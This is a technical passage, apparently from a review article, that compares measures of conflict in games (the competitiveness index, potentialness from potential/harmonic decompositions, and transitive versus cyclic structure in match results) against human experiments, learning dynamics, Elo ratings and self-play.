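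Mengel found less cooperation where RISK was higher and more where EFF was higher, across 73 games that people played once or with changing partners. Both results support the index. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2021) repeated the analysis on the 36 games that satisfy both T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The coefficient on RISK shrank from −0.255 to −0.045 and was no longer statistically significant. RISK is the quantity most strongly linked to the index in this dataset, but its effect on cooperation depends on which games the analyst includes.

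Gächter and colleagues also ran their own experiment. Sixty-two students each made a single choice in 15 prisoner's dilemmas, without learning any results until the end, and were paid for one game drawn at random. The paper doesn't report the CCI, but it gives all the payoffs and cooperation rates. Across the 15 games, the correlation between the index and the cooperation rate is about −0.80 (own calculation). One printed payoff, R = 5.6 in the third game, contradicts the ratios printed beside it, which imply 6.6, but the correlation is −0.80 with either number. Five of the games show both the trend and the exceptions:

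| T, R, P, S (in pounds) | CCI (own calculation) | Students who cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 10.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.56 | 77% |
| 9.8, 5, 0.2, 0 | 0.74 | 76% |
| 12, 8.4, 4.8, 4.6 | 0.75 | 53% |
| 12, 8.4, 4.8, 0 | 0.91 | 60% |
| 9.8, 5, 4.8, 0 | 1.00 | 37% |

The second and third games have almost the same index, but their cooperation rates differ by 23 percentage points. Mutual cooperation yields 25 times the reward of mutual defection in the second game, but less than twice the reward in the third.

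A much older and simpler measure does about as well. Anatol Rapoport's K-index, from 1967, is K = (R − P)/(T − S), the gain from mutual cooperation divided by the gap between the best and worst payoffs. Gächter and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.82 between K and cooperation in the 15 games. The equivalent figure for the CCI is about −0.84 (own calculation), and for EFF alone it is 0.92. The similarity is no accident, because for any symmetric prisoner's dilemma the CCI formula simplifies to

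CCI = 1/(1 + K² + L²/2), where L = (R + P − T − S)/(T − S).

L is usually small, so the index is close to 1/(1 + K²), and the two measures give nearly the same ranking of prisoner's dilemmas. The CCI has the advantage of also applying to games with more players and strategies.

In a second experiment, Gächter and colleagues varied RISK, TEMPT and EFF independently across eight games. The correlation between the index and cooperation was about −0.92 among 159 students and −0.75 among 121 online workers (own calculations). In one pair of games, lowering the lone cooperator's payoff from 180 to 40 made cooperation riskier, and cooperation fell slightly, from 38% to 33% among the students and from 50% to 48% among the online workers. The index also fell, from 0.91 to 0.88, when it should have risen. This happened because the lower payoff made the pair's combined earnings vary more from cell to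 cell, which counts as common interest in the formula. The differences in cooperation were not significant, but the index could make the same error in an environment where the added risk mattered more.

Participants who see many games in a row may respond to whatever changes between them. Gächter, Lee and colleagues therefore added an experiment in which each person played only one game (*The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, 2024), bringing the total across three experiments to 1,993 people. Only EFF had a significant effect in the new experiment. In all three, people cooperated more when the gains from mutual cooperation were greater. This is consistent with the index, because those gains are the numerator of K.

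This evidence doesn't transfer directly to trained agents. In all of these games, defection earns more whatever the other player does, so, as Gächter and colleagues point out, the relative size of the payoffs wouldn't matter to people who cared only about their own earnings. The index predicted how much people cooperated because many of them also cared about something else. An agent trained only on its own reward has no such motive, although the size of the payoffs can still affect how quickly it learns.

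Contests are more relevant to such agents, because a selfish player's best choice changes with the rules. In an experiment by Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, each of two players divided 20 units between production and fighting. If they spent x_1 and x_2 on fighting, they produced (20 − x_1)(20 − x_2) together, and the first player's share of this output was x_1^r/(x_1^r + x_2^r). A higher r makes a small advantage in fighting more decisive. Demuynck and colleagues give an index of 0.236 for r = 1 and 0.433 for r = 4, and report that people spent more on fighting and earned less at r = 4.

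Those two values appear to be wrong. The calculation subtracts a mean payoff of v/8, which is 2.5 for v = 20. But when the players choose every split with equal probability, their joint product averages 100, so each player's mean payoff is 50, or v²/8. With that correction, the index is about 0.40 for r = 1 and 0.62 for r = 4 (own calculation). The index is still higher for r = 4, so the comparison with behaviour holds. Selfish players also have more incentive to fight at r = 4. In equilibrium, each spends about 6.7 units on fighting at r = 1 and 13.3 at r = 4, and each player's payoff falls from about 89 to 22 (own calculation).

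### A test on public goods

In a public goods game, the index can change a lot while a selfish player's best choice stays the same. Each of N players has one unit and contributes any part of it, g_i, to a common pool. Each player receives α for every unit in the pool, so player i earns 1 − g_i + αΣg_j. When α is between 1/N and 1, the group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by contributing nothing.

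The pool pays every player the same amount, so it belongs entirely to the common-interest part. The zero-sum part contains only the differences in what the players contribute, and does not depend on α. The common-interest part grows with (αN − 1)², because each contributed unit raises the group's total by αN − 1. Demuynck and colleagues obtain

CCI = (N − 1)/[(αN − 1)² + N − 1].

With four players, the formula gives these values (own calculations):

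| α | CCI | Change in own payoff per unit contributed | A selfish player's contribution in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.89 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.43 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 0.25 | +0.01 | 1 |

The index has no threshold at the point where the dilemma disappears. It falls by more than half between α = 0.40 and α = 0.75, even though a selfish player in a one-shot game contributes nothing at both values, and it barely changes between 0.99 and 1.01, where that player switches to contributing everything. The self-interest level, which depends on how much of its own reward an agent can keep while cooperation remains the better choice, reaches its maximum where the dilemma disappears.

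The fall in the index is more informative when the same players meet repeatedly. Suppose everyone contributes fully until somebody fails to, and then nobody contributes again. This arrangement holds if the discount factor γ is at least (1 − α)/(α(N − 1)), which is 0.5 at α = 0.40 and 0.11 at α = 0.75 (own calculation). Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain when the index is lower, provided that the agents can observe one another and learn to respond.

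The index is less reliable for comparing different games. The orchard table without Strip has an index of 0.66 and no dilemma, while the four-player public good at α = 0.75 has a dilemma but an index of only 0.43. An analyst who ranked the two by the index would wrongly expect more conflict in the orchard table.

Group size creates a similar problem. With α fixed at 0.5, the index is 0.75 for four players, 0.36 for ten and 0.04 for a hundred (own calculations), because each contribution benefits more people. A player who contributes loses 0.5 in every case. By the index, a hundred players have almost entirely shared interests, even though each still gains by keeping everything. In Commons Harvest, by contrast, Willis and colleagues found that the larger groups failed to preserve the apples.

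The index also counts shared losses as common interest. Suppose the players of the original prisoner's dilemma gain a third option, Wreck. Each player gets −10 if one of them uses it and −20 if both do. Wreck is worse for its user than either other option whatever the partner does, so the only equilibrium is still mutual defection. But the index drops from 0.85 to 0.02 (own calculation), because the large shared losses now account for nearly all the variation. A driving game could produce the same effect if the analyst filled its payoff table using random policies that constantly crash into each other. Demuynck and colleagues give a figure of only about 0.48 for a contest over a fixed prize in which the players' spending is lost.

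The nonstrategic component, the part of a player's payoff that depends only on what the others do, causes a related distortion. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma receives an extra 10 whenever its partner cooperates, the gain from defecting does not change, but the index falls to 0.61 (own calculation). *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) contains an example of the opposite mismatch, a zero-sum game in which one function shared by both players describes all of their incentives.

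Deleting every strategy that is always worse than another before calculating the index would solve the problem with Wreck, but it would not work for the prisoner's dilemma. It would remove cooperation, leaving a single cell with no variation to measure.

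## Measuring potential and harmonic components

The competitiveness index changes even when a player receives a bonus that depends only on its partner's choice and gives it no reason to act differently. In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Ozan Candogan and three colleagues introduced a decomposition that avoids this by using only incentives, meaning what a player gains or loses by changing its own strategy. It splits any game into three components. In the potential component, one function shared by all players describes their incentives. The harmonic component contains incentives that run in cycles, and the nonstrategic component doesn't affect anyone's choices. Potentialness compares the potential and harmonic components, and ranges from 0 for a game with no potential component to 1 for a game with no harmonic component.

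### Outcomes as points and gains as arrows

To apply the method, an analyst treats every cell of the payoff table as a point and draws an arrow between any two cells that differ only in one player's strategy. Each arrow is labeled with that player's gain from switching. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 has four arrows. From mutual cooperation, either player gains 2 by defecting. Once one player has defected, the other gains 1 by defecting too.

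If a function assigns 0 to mutual cooperation, 2 to each outcome with a lone defector, and 3 to mutual defection, then each of the four gains equals the increase in value along its arrow. Game theorists call this function a potential, and a game that has one is a potential game. The changes in potential around all four outcomes and back to the start sum to zero: 2 + 1 − 1 − 2 = 0.

Matching pennies has no potential. Two players each show heads or tails, and Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match, while Column wins 1 from Row if they differ. If both show heads, Column gains 2 by switching to tails. Row then gains 2 by switching to tails, Column gains 2 by switching back to heads, and Row gains 2 by doing the same. A potential would have to rise at each of these four steps, which is impossible because they end where they began. The game is purely harmonic because, at every outcome, the total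 gain from switches leading in equals the total gain from switches leading out.

For a game that mixes both kinds of incentive, the analyst looks for the heights φ that fit the gains best, by minimising

Σ [gain(a → b) − (φ(b) − φ(a))]²

over all arrows. The fitted differences in height are the potential component, and the errors of the fit are the harmonic component. Since this is an orthogonal projection, the squared sizes of the two components add up to the total of the squared gains. Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, define potentialness as

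P = ‖p‖ / (‖p‖ + ‖h‖),

where ‖p‖ and ‖h‖ are the square roots of the summed squares of the potential and harmonic components.

### A game with adjustable conflict

Suppose each player's payoff is c times their payoff in a coordination game, where both get 1 if their coins match and 0 otherwise, plus m times their payoff in matching pennies. If the coins match, Row gets c + m and Column gets c − m. If they differ, Row gets −m and Column gets m.

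Row gains c + 2m by switching to a match, and Column gains 2m − c by switching away from one. A full loop contains two switches by each player, so its gains total 8m. In a two-by-two game the harmonic component is the same on all four arrows of the loop, so it is 2m per arrow. Subtracting that leaves c on each of Row's arrows and −c on each of Column's, which are the differences in a potential that is c higher at matching outcomes than at the others. Over four arrows, ‖p‖ = 2c and ‖h‖ = 4m, so P = c/(c + 2m).

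With m fixed at 1, increasing c gives these values (own calculations):

| c | Payoffs if coins match | Payoffs if they differ | Potentialness | CCI | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 2, 0 | −1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.80 | none |
| 2 | 3, 1 | −1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | both matches, with Column indifferent |
| 3 | 4, 2 | −1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.31 | both matches |

In a pure equilibrium, no player chooses at random. Column gains by leaving a match whenever c is below 2m, so pure equilibria appear exactly where potentialness reaches one half. The competitiveness index here is 4m²/(c² + 4m²), which is also the harmonic share of the squared gains. The two agree in this unusually simple game because heads and tails are equally good on average and neither player's average payoff depends on what the other does.

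### Splitting a larger table

If two players have the same number of strategies, an analyst can replace the least-squares fit with averages:

1. For each strategy of the opponent, average the player's payoffs over its own strategies. These averages are the nonstrategic component. Subtract them.
2. For each of the player's own strategies, average what remains over the opponent's strategies. This is the strategy's *own effect*, or how good it is on average. Subtract it too.
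3. What is left is the interaction. Split it into a common-interest part and a zero-sum part, as for the competitiveness index.

The potential component consists of the own effects and the common-interest part of the interaction, and the harmonic component is the zero-sum part. When players have different numbers of strategies, a harmonic game need not be zero-sum. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* gives an example in which one player has two strategies, the other has three, and the payoffs are 3 and −2 or the reverse.

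In the orchard with Wander, Graze and Strip, the own effects are −3.67, 0.67 and 3. The harmonic component is a game of rock-paper-scissors with stakes of about 1.17, in which Graze beats Wander, Strip beats Graze and Wander beats Strip. The squared gains sum to 427 for the potential component and 49 for the harmonic component, so potentialness is 0.75 (own calculations). The own effects are large enough to make Strip the best reply to every action, so selfish players would not cycle despite the harmonic component. Removing Strip raises potentialness to 1.

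Tables with more players require the full projection. Bichler and colleagues calculate a matrix for it once per table size and then reuse it. The calculation took two to three minutes for three players with 12 strategies each, or four players with seven each, but the matrix grows exponentially with the number of players.

### What the incentives leave out

The harmonic component represents only some of the conflicts between the players' interests, although *Flows and Decompositions of Games* describes it as representing them in general. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, has no harmonic component, so its potentialness is 1, but its competitiveness index is 0.85.

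The difference comes partly from the nonstrategic component. Row's average payoff is 4 if Column cooperates and 0.5 if Column defects, and Row can't influence which it gets. Subtracting these averages, and the same ones for Column, gives a new table:

| | Original payoffs | Without the nonstrategic component |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Only Column defects | 0, 5 | −0.5, 1 |
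| Only Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, −0.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The gains from switching are unchanged, but the index has dropped to 0.45 (own calculation), and both players now prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The remaining 0.45 comes from the own effects. Defecting is worth on average 1.5 more than cooperating, and when only one player defects, the index counts the difference between the two players' own effects as conflict.

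Different nonstrategic payoffs could put this game's index anywhere from 0 to about 0.95 without changing any incentives (own calculation). More generally, *Flows and Decompositions of Games* shows that any game has a version with the same gains from switching strategies, in which the pure equilibria are exactly the Pareto optimal outcomes, those where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. The incentives alone therefore can't show whether an equilibrium is bad for the players.

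Potentialness is therefore a poor measure of how much harm agents are likely to do each other. Agents choosing once for their own reward would learn to defect in both versions of the table, but only the original leaves them worse off than if they had cooperated. Leaving out the nonstrategic component matters even more when play is repeated. Patient players can sustain cooperation in the original game, but without that component they have no reason to try, because mutual cooperation gives each of them 1.5 less than mutual defection.

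The same problem affects every dilemma that fits on a Schelling diagram. If C(x) and D(x) are the diagram's curves for cooperating and defecting, then the function

φ(k) = Σ [C(x) − D(x)], summed from x = 0 to k − 1,

is a potential for the game, where k is the total number of cooperators. A player who starts cooperating when x others already do gains C(x) − D(x), which is exactly how much φ rises. Potentialness is therefore 1 for every such game in which switching ever makes a difference (own derivation). It is the same for the stag hunt, for a public good that nobody will pay for, and for a game where everyone is happy to cooperate.

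### Games equivalent to both extremes

Two games are strategically equivalent if every player's gains from switching strategies are the same in both. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018) uses this equivalence to split any game into four parts: a common-interest part, a zero-sum part, a nonstrategic part, and a part strategically equivalent to both a zero-sum game and a common-interest game. For two players, the averaging procedure produces these same four parts, and the own effects are the fourth.

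It sounds contradictory for a game to be equivalent to both extremes, but a slightly milder prisoner's dilemma has this property. Lowering the temptation payoff from 5 to 4 means that defecting always gains exactly 1, whatever the partner does. The three games below then have identical incentives (own calculations):

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Common-interest version | Zero-sum version |
|---|---|---|---|
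| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only Column defects | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Only Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| CCI | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |

Each defection gives both players 1 in the common-interest version and takes 1 from the partner in the zero-sum version. A selfish player defects in all three versions because defecting always adds the same amount to its own payoff. Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove that in two-player games of this kind, each player almost always has a strictly dominant strategy, meaning one that is better than every alternative regardless of what the other player does.

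A quick test shows whether a two-player game is a potential game or equivalent to a zero-sum game. The test takes two strategies for each player, adds each player's payoffs in the same two diagonally opposite cells, and subtracts their payoffs in the other two. If the two players' results are equal for every choice of strategies, the game is a potential game. If they always add up to zero, it is equivalent to a zero-sum game. In the original prisoner's dilemma, the result is 3 + 1 − 5 − 0 = −1 for both players, so it is a potential game but not quite equivalent to a zero-sum game. The players' own effects account for 90% of the squared gains, and a small common-interest interaction accounts for the rest (own calculation).

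With three or more players, equivalence to a zero-sum game is much weaker evidence that an environment is competitive. Hwang and Rey-Bellet use the example of firms that each choose how much to produce, with the price falling as total output rises. When two firms both produce more, each reduces the other's revenue. Suppose a third firm receives a payment equal to their combined loss from that interaction. It has no control over the payment, so its incentives don't change, but the payoffs from the interaction now add up to zero. If the third firm instead suffers the same loss as the other two, the interaction becomes one of common interest. Either adjustment can be made to any interaction that leaves out at least one player. A three-player environment consisting only of friendly two-player encounters is therefore equivalent to a zero-sum game.

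### What potentialness predicts about learning

In a potential game, every improvement by one player raises the shared function, so a sequence of improvements can't cycle and eventually reaches a pure equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues tested how far this result extends to games with a harmonic component. They generated a million games for each combination of number of players and number of strategies, drawing every payoff at random between 0 and 1, and sorted the games into 20 bands of potentialness.

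The learners used online mirror descent, which repeatedly shifts probability towards strategies with higher expected payoffs. They started by choosing uniformly at random and had 2,000 rounds to reach an equilibrium. A run counted as converged if each player's payoff came within one part in 100 million of what its best reply would have earned. Learning rarely converged in games with potentialness below 0.4 and usually converged in games above 0.6.

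The convergence test included only games with at least one strict pure equilibrium, where any player who switches alone does worse. This restriction was reasonable because other equilibria are not stable under this type of learning. It also means the test measured whether learners find such an equilibrium when one exists. Higher potentialness also made such an equilibrium more likely to exist, but an analyst who has the payoff table can check directly whether there is one.

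The pattern held when the learners started from 25 random points in each game instead of from uniform play. But games with similar potentialness varied a lot in how often learning converged, so the measure describes groups of games better than it predicts the outcome of a single game. Average potentialness also fell as the random games got larger, so a difference between a table of three policies and a table of ten may reflect their sizes more than the environments.

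Potentialness was less sensitive to size in structured games. Bichler and colleagues calculated it for several auctions and contests, and found that it levelled off as they allowed more finely spaced bids. The all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins but everyone pays, had the lowest value, and learning did not converge. Values were much higher for first-price auctions, second-price auctions and the Tullock contest, in which a player's chance of winning is its share of total spending, and learning converged in all three.

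The all-pay auction and the Tullock contest are both equivalent to zero-sum games when the prize is worth the same to everyone. With two bidders, giving each one whatever the other spends makes their payoffs always add up to the value of the prize, without changing either bidder's incentives. Yet learning converges in only one of the two games, so this equivalence doesn't determine whether learning converges. Potentialness was the better predictor in this comparison.

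Bichler and colleagues varied the potentialness of each game by mixing its potential and harmonic components in different proportions, and ran the learners from 100 random starts. In every game, learning began to converge above a threshold of potentialness, which coincided with the appearance of a strict pure equilibrium. The threshold differed between games and was highest for the all-pay auction, so the value of one half in the coin game is not a general rule.

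Private information made learning easier. In another set of calculations, each bidder knew only its own value for the prize, and potentialness rose with the number of possible values in every auction and contest tested. In the all-pay auction, two or four possible values were enough to create a pure equilibrium, and learning converged to it. The rules for winning and paying had not changed, so a designer who wants stable bidding may also need to consider what the agents observe.

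These experiments measured whether learning converges, not whether agents cooperate. The same learners converged in the prisoner's dilemma, where the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so high potentialness can predict a stable outcome that is bad for everyone.

### Cycles and chaos

In a purely harmonic game, choosing uniformly at random is always an equilibrium, but learners may never settle there. Exponential weights is a learning rule under which a strategy's probability grows exponentially with its accumulated payoff. Bichler and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Legacci and colleagues that this rule, in continuous time, does not converge in any harmonic game. Play instead keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it started, a property called Poincaré recurrence. In matching pennies, for example, each player's preference for heads rises and falls in turn.

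A harmonic component doesn't guarantee that learning will cycle, because the outcome can also depend on the learning rule. In fictitious play, each player chooses the best reply to how often its opponent has used each strategy so far. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* reports that a continuous-time version of this rule converges to uniformly random play in two-player harmonic games where both players have the same number of strategies.

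Updating in discrete steps can make learning chaotic, so that tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. Cheung and Tao (2021), in *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions*, studied this by tracking the volume of a small cloud of starting points, where each point lists the accumulated payoff of every strategy. Under multiplicative weights, the step-by-step version of exponential weights, the zero-sum part of the game expands the cloud and the coordination part shrinks it. Chaos occurs where the zero-sum part dominates. In the coin game with small steps, the cloud switches from expanding to shrinking as c rises past 2m (own calculation), which is also where the first pure equilibria appear.

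Chaotic or cyclic learning would make it hard to predict conflict from any fixed property of the environment, because the agents' behavior would depend on when training stopped. But such learning isn't itself conflict, and agents whose strategies keep cycling may harm each other less than agents who have settled on mutual defection.

*Priority Coordination Games* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) analyses learners who occasionally reconsider their choice and only slightly favour the better options. When agents choose almost at random like this, to a first approximation the potential component determines how often each outcome occurs, and the harmonic component determines the circulation between outcomes, meaning how much more often the agents move one way around a loop than the other. The approximation gets worse as the agents become more responsive to payoffs, so it describes the start of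 training better than the end.

### Comparing potential shares between designs

Lin and colleagues also show why ranking environments by the relative size of the two components is risky. Their example is an intersection without traffic lights, where each vehicle announces a priority level and higher levels go first. In the smallest version, vehicles A and B are on crossing paths, and each announces low or high priority. A goes first if they tie, and going second lowers a vehicle's payoff by 1.

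If both announce low, B gains 1 by switching to high, and A then gains 1 by switching too. B and then A can switch back to low without gaining or losing anything. The gains around this loop of four switches add up to 2, so the harmonic component is 0.5 per arrow. The potential component is the same size, which makes potentialness 0.5. The game has two pure equilibria, and A goes first in both.

If the designer charges 0.01 for announcing high, potentialness falls only from 0.5 to 0.495, but the pure equilibria disappear. B stops announcing high to avoid the charge, since it gains nothing from high priority. A then does the same, which gives B a reason to announce high again. If the designer instead gives a bonus of 2 for announcing high, potentialness rises to 0.83 (own calculations). The harmonic component is 0.5 per arrow in all three designs because the vehicles' contest over who goes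 first has not changed.

Lin and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the game consists of two-player interactions. Charging or paying players for their own actions changes the potential component but not the harmonic component, so a designer can bring the potential share as close to 1 as desired by making the payments large enough. Lin and colleagues conclude that shares are comparable between designs only if the own effects are on a fixed scale, and they treat the sizes of both components as more fundamental than the ratio. They also state that neither size predicts whether pure equilibria exist. This is consistent with the results for random games, where higher potentialness made equilibria more likely on average, but it shows that the pattern can fail in a designed environment.

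The same caution applies to games such as Gathering. Adding a small energy penalty for firing the beam would change how each agent's actions affect its own reward. This could raise or lower potentialness even if the agents' conflict over apples stayed the same.

An analyst also has to check which ratio a paper reports. The potential share used by Lin and colleagues compares the squared sizes of the potential and harmonic components, while potentialness compares the sizes themselves. In their eight-vehicle intersection, the harmonic component makes up one fifth of the squared gains, which corresponds to a potentialness of 0.67. The 0.4 and 0.6 thresholds for random games correspond to potential shares of about 0.31 and 0.69 (own calculations).

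Both ratios also depend on how the analyst scales each player's payoffs. Multiplying Row's payoffs in rock-paper-scissors by ten raises potentialness from 0 to 0.45 (own calculation), although the game still has no pure equilibrium.

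## Measuring transitive and cyclic structure

Chess and rock-paper-scissors are both zero-sum, so the competitiveness index is 1 for both. They differ in whether a single ranking can predict who wins. A chess player who beats strong opponents will usually beat weak ones too, but rock beats scissors and loses to paper however well anyone plays. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) separates these two patterns in a table of match results. The transitive component is the part explained by giving each agent one skill rating, and the cyclic component is the remainder, as in rock-paper-scissors.

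### Splitting a table of results

The method needs a symmetric game, in which both players have the same options. Chess qualifies if each pair plays twice and swaps colours. Each cell of the table holds the margin by which one agent beats another, and the split takes three steps:

1. Average each agent's margins over all the agents, counting 0 for a match against itself. This average is the agent's rating.
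2. Subtract the difference in ratings from each margin. What remains is the cyclic component.
3. Add up the squared rating differences over all pairs and divide by the sum of the squared margins. The result is the transitive share.

Suppose agent 1 beats agent 2 by 3, agent 2 beats agent 3 by 2, and agent 3 beats agent 1 by 1. The ratings are 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3.

| Match | Margin | Difference in ratings | Remainder |
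|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 against 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 against 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The remainder is a game of rock-paper-scissors with a margin of 2. The squared margins add up to 14 and the squared rating differences to 2, so the transitive share is 1/7. The ratings predict these matches poorly. Agent 1 has the highest rating but loses to agent 3, and agent 2 beats agent 3 although their ratings are equal. The harmonic component comes from related mathematics, applied to incentives instead of match results.

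When a match only has a winner and a loser, the margin can be the probability of winning minus one half, or the logarithm of the odds. The choice matters, because a table without any cycles can still have a cyclic component. If n agents form a perfect ladder, in which the better agent always wins, every margin is the same and the transitive share is 2(n + 1)/(3n). That is 8/9 for three agents and falls towards 2/3 as n grows (own derivation). Ratings can't fit these equal margins, because they imply that the top agent beats the bottom one by more than it beats its neighbour. Log-odds don't solve this, since they are infinite when one side always wins. A useful check is to count the actual cycles, meaning groups of three agents in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

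The ratings and the transitive share also depend on which agents are included. Adding a second scissors agent to rock-paper-scissors gives rock a positive rating, because rock now beats two opponents and loses to one, and raises the transitive share from 0 to 0.1 (own calculation).

### The limits of Elo ratings

Researchers often summarise match results with Elo ratings, which chess organisations use. The Elo system assumes that the gap between two players' ratings determines each player's chance of winning. On the usual scale, a player rated 100 points higher should win about 64% of the time. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected.

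*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that when the results have a cyclic component, the final ratings depend on who plays whom. In the three-agent table, this effect is large enough to change which agent ranks first, even though no agent plays better or worse. With the table's margins treated as log-odds, agent 1 gets the highest rating if agents 1 and 3 never meet, agent 2 does if agents 1 and 2 never meet, and agent 3 does if agents 2 and 3 never meet (own calculation).

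Hamilton and colleagues also proved that a fixed schedule linking all the players leads to only one set of final ratings. They cite earlier work in which ratings failed to converge because the choice of opponents depended on the current ratings. Anyone tracking progress with Elo should therefore test every snapshot against the same opponents, equally often.

*On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) showed that Elo can put players in the wrong order even without cycles. Suppose player 1 beats each of two others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Only player 1 usually beats both opponents, but player 2 wins more games overall and gets a higher Elo rating. Rating players by their mean margin produces the same wrong order, and about a third of the sum of the squared margins counts as cyclic (own calculations).

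Bertrand and colleagues fix this by giving each player a second number, consistency, which describes how reliably the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. Their method predicted unseen results better than Elo, especially in games that researchers regard as cyclic, such as simplified poker.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, hypothesised that the games people play for enjoyment are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling at that skill level. The shape is wide in the middle because players of middling skill have many styles that counter one another. It narrows towards the highest skill levels, where skill decides most matches and style matters less. The bottom is also narrow, because few strategies lose to everybody.

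To measure the width, Czarnecki and colleagues introduced Nash clustering. The analyst finds an equilibrium of the whole table, puts every agent with nonzero probability into the first cluster, removes those agents, and repeats with the rest. If there are several equilibria, the analyst uses the one that spreads its probability most evenly. A perfect ladder gives clusters of one agent each. In the three-agent table, the equilibrium probabilities of agents 1, 2 and 3 are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, so all three belong to one cluster (own calculation). Agent 3 has the highest probability despite its low rating because it is the only one that beats agent 1.

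The nine games in the study were tic-tac-toe, a version of tic-tac-toe in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and StarCraft II. For each game except StarCraft II, the researchers generated 2,000 search programs with different search depths and random seeds. Some of the programs tried to lose. Removing programs with identical results left about 1,000 per game. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at intermediate skill levels and smaller at low and high levels.

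Several games that theorists study did not fit the pattern. In Blotto, two players each divide a fixed number of units among several fields and try to win more fields than the opponent. The clusters in this game kept growing as skill increased. A strong player has to be unpredictable about which fields get the most units, so the best play mixes many strategies.

The StarCraft II result is weaker evidence than the others. Its 900 agents came from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the shape may result more from that training process than from the game. None of the early agents tried to lose, and all the later ones had trained to beat them, which made the bottom of the shape narrow.

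The spinning-top shape can also appear without any real game. Czarnecki and colleagues gave imaginary agents random strengths from a bell curve and added a random adjustment to each pairing, and the resulting table had the same shape. Cycles were most common at middle strengths because most of the agents were there. The shape therefore depends partly on how many agents the analyst samples at each level of skill.

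A theorem in the same paper gives a more basic reason to treat the measure as a property of the agents. Go programs could spend their first 180 moves signalling an identity through the order in which they place their stones. Each program would then look up in a shared table which of the two should win, and the designated loser would resign. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, so Go has cycles at least 2^1000 strategies long. Nobody would train such programs, but they are legal, and a population of them could have almost any transitive share, so the rules of Go alone do not determine that share.

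### Chess between people

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the spinning top in human play, using a collection of more than one billion games from two online chess servers. They sampled 120,000 games per month from Lichess, the larger source, grouped players by rating, and treated each rating range as a single strategy. Both the clusters and the number of three-way cycles were largest at ratings of about 1300 to 1700 in every year from 2013 to 2020.

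The method Sanjaya and colleagues used could have produced some of this pattern. When no games existed between two rating groups, they filled the gap with the result that Elo predicts, and Elo predictions never contain cycles. Such gaps are most likely at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players. They also treated everyone in a rating group as one strategy, which hides individual styles, so a cycle between groups isn't a cycle between particular players. Most players are rated between 1300 and 1700, and Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that people get stuck there because they face so many counter-strategies. But the data show only that cyclic structure and the number of players peak in the same range.

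Bertrand and colleagues kept individual players separate in their analysis of 4.7 million Lichess games, each between a player rated at least 2400 and one rated at least 2200. When they included only pairs who had played each other more than 80 times, the main component was fully transitive. StarCraft II tournament results looked less transitive than chess, even for pairs with more than 200 games. The chess result fits the spinning top's narrow upper end but doesn't test its wide middle, because the data contain only strong players.

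Strong players may also form a clear hierarchy because they play alike. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) shows that as agents become more similar, their results approach a perfect hierarchy on average. Selection that makes a population more uniform could therefore remove cycles from its results, even if the game has many counter-strategies that no agent currently plays.

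### Whether self-play improves or goes in circles

The split is most useful for predicting how training will progress. In a transitive game, an agent that improves against one opponent improves against all of them, so repeatedly beating the latest version produces stronger agents overall. In the three-agent table, agent 3 beats agent 1, agent 2 beats agent 3, and agent 1 beats agent 2, so self-play that starts with agent 1 moves to agent 3, then agent 2, then back to agent 1. Each new agent beats the one before it, but there is no overall progress.

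The transitive share of a whole table can be high even when the strongest agents beat each other in a cycle. Suppose three agents play rock-paper-scissors, each win has a margin of 1, and all three beat a fourth agent by 10. The transitive share is 0.99 (own calculation), yet self-play among the best three still cycles. An analyst should repeat the calculation with only the strongest agents.

Training against several opponents at once can prevent cycling. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that if the training population includes a whole Nash cluster, any new agent that beats everyone in the population belongs to a stronger cluster. They tested the effect of population size by simulating training on their tables. Each simulation started with the k weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest one with the weakest agent that beat the current population on average. Small populations cycled,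 but above a critical size almost all the simulations reached the strongest agents. One agent was enough in a purely transitive game, while no population was large enough in a purely cyclic game.

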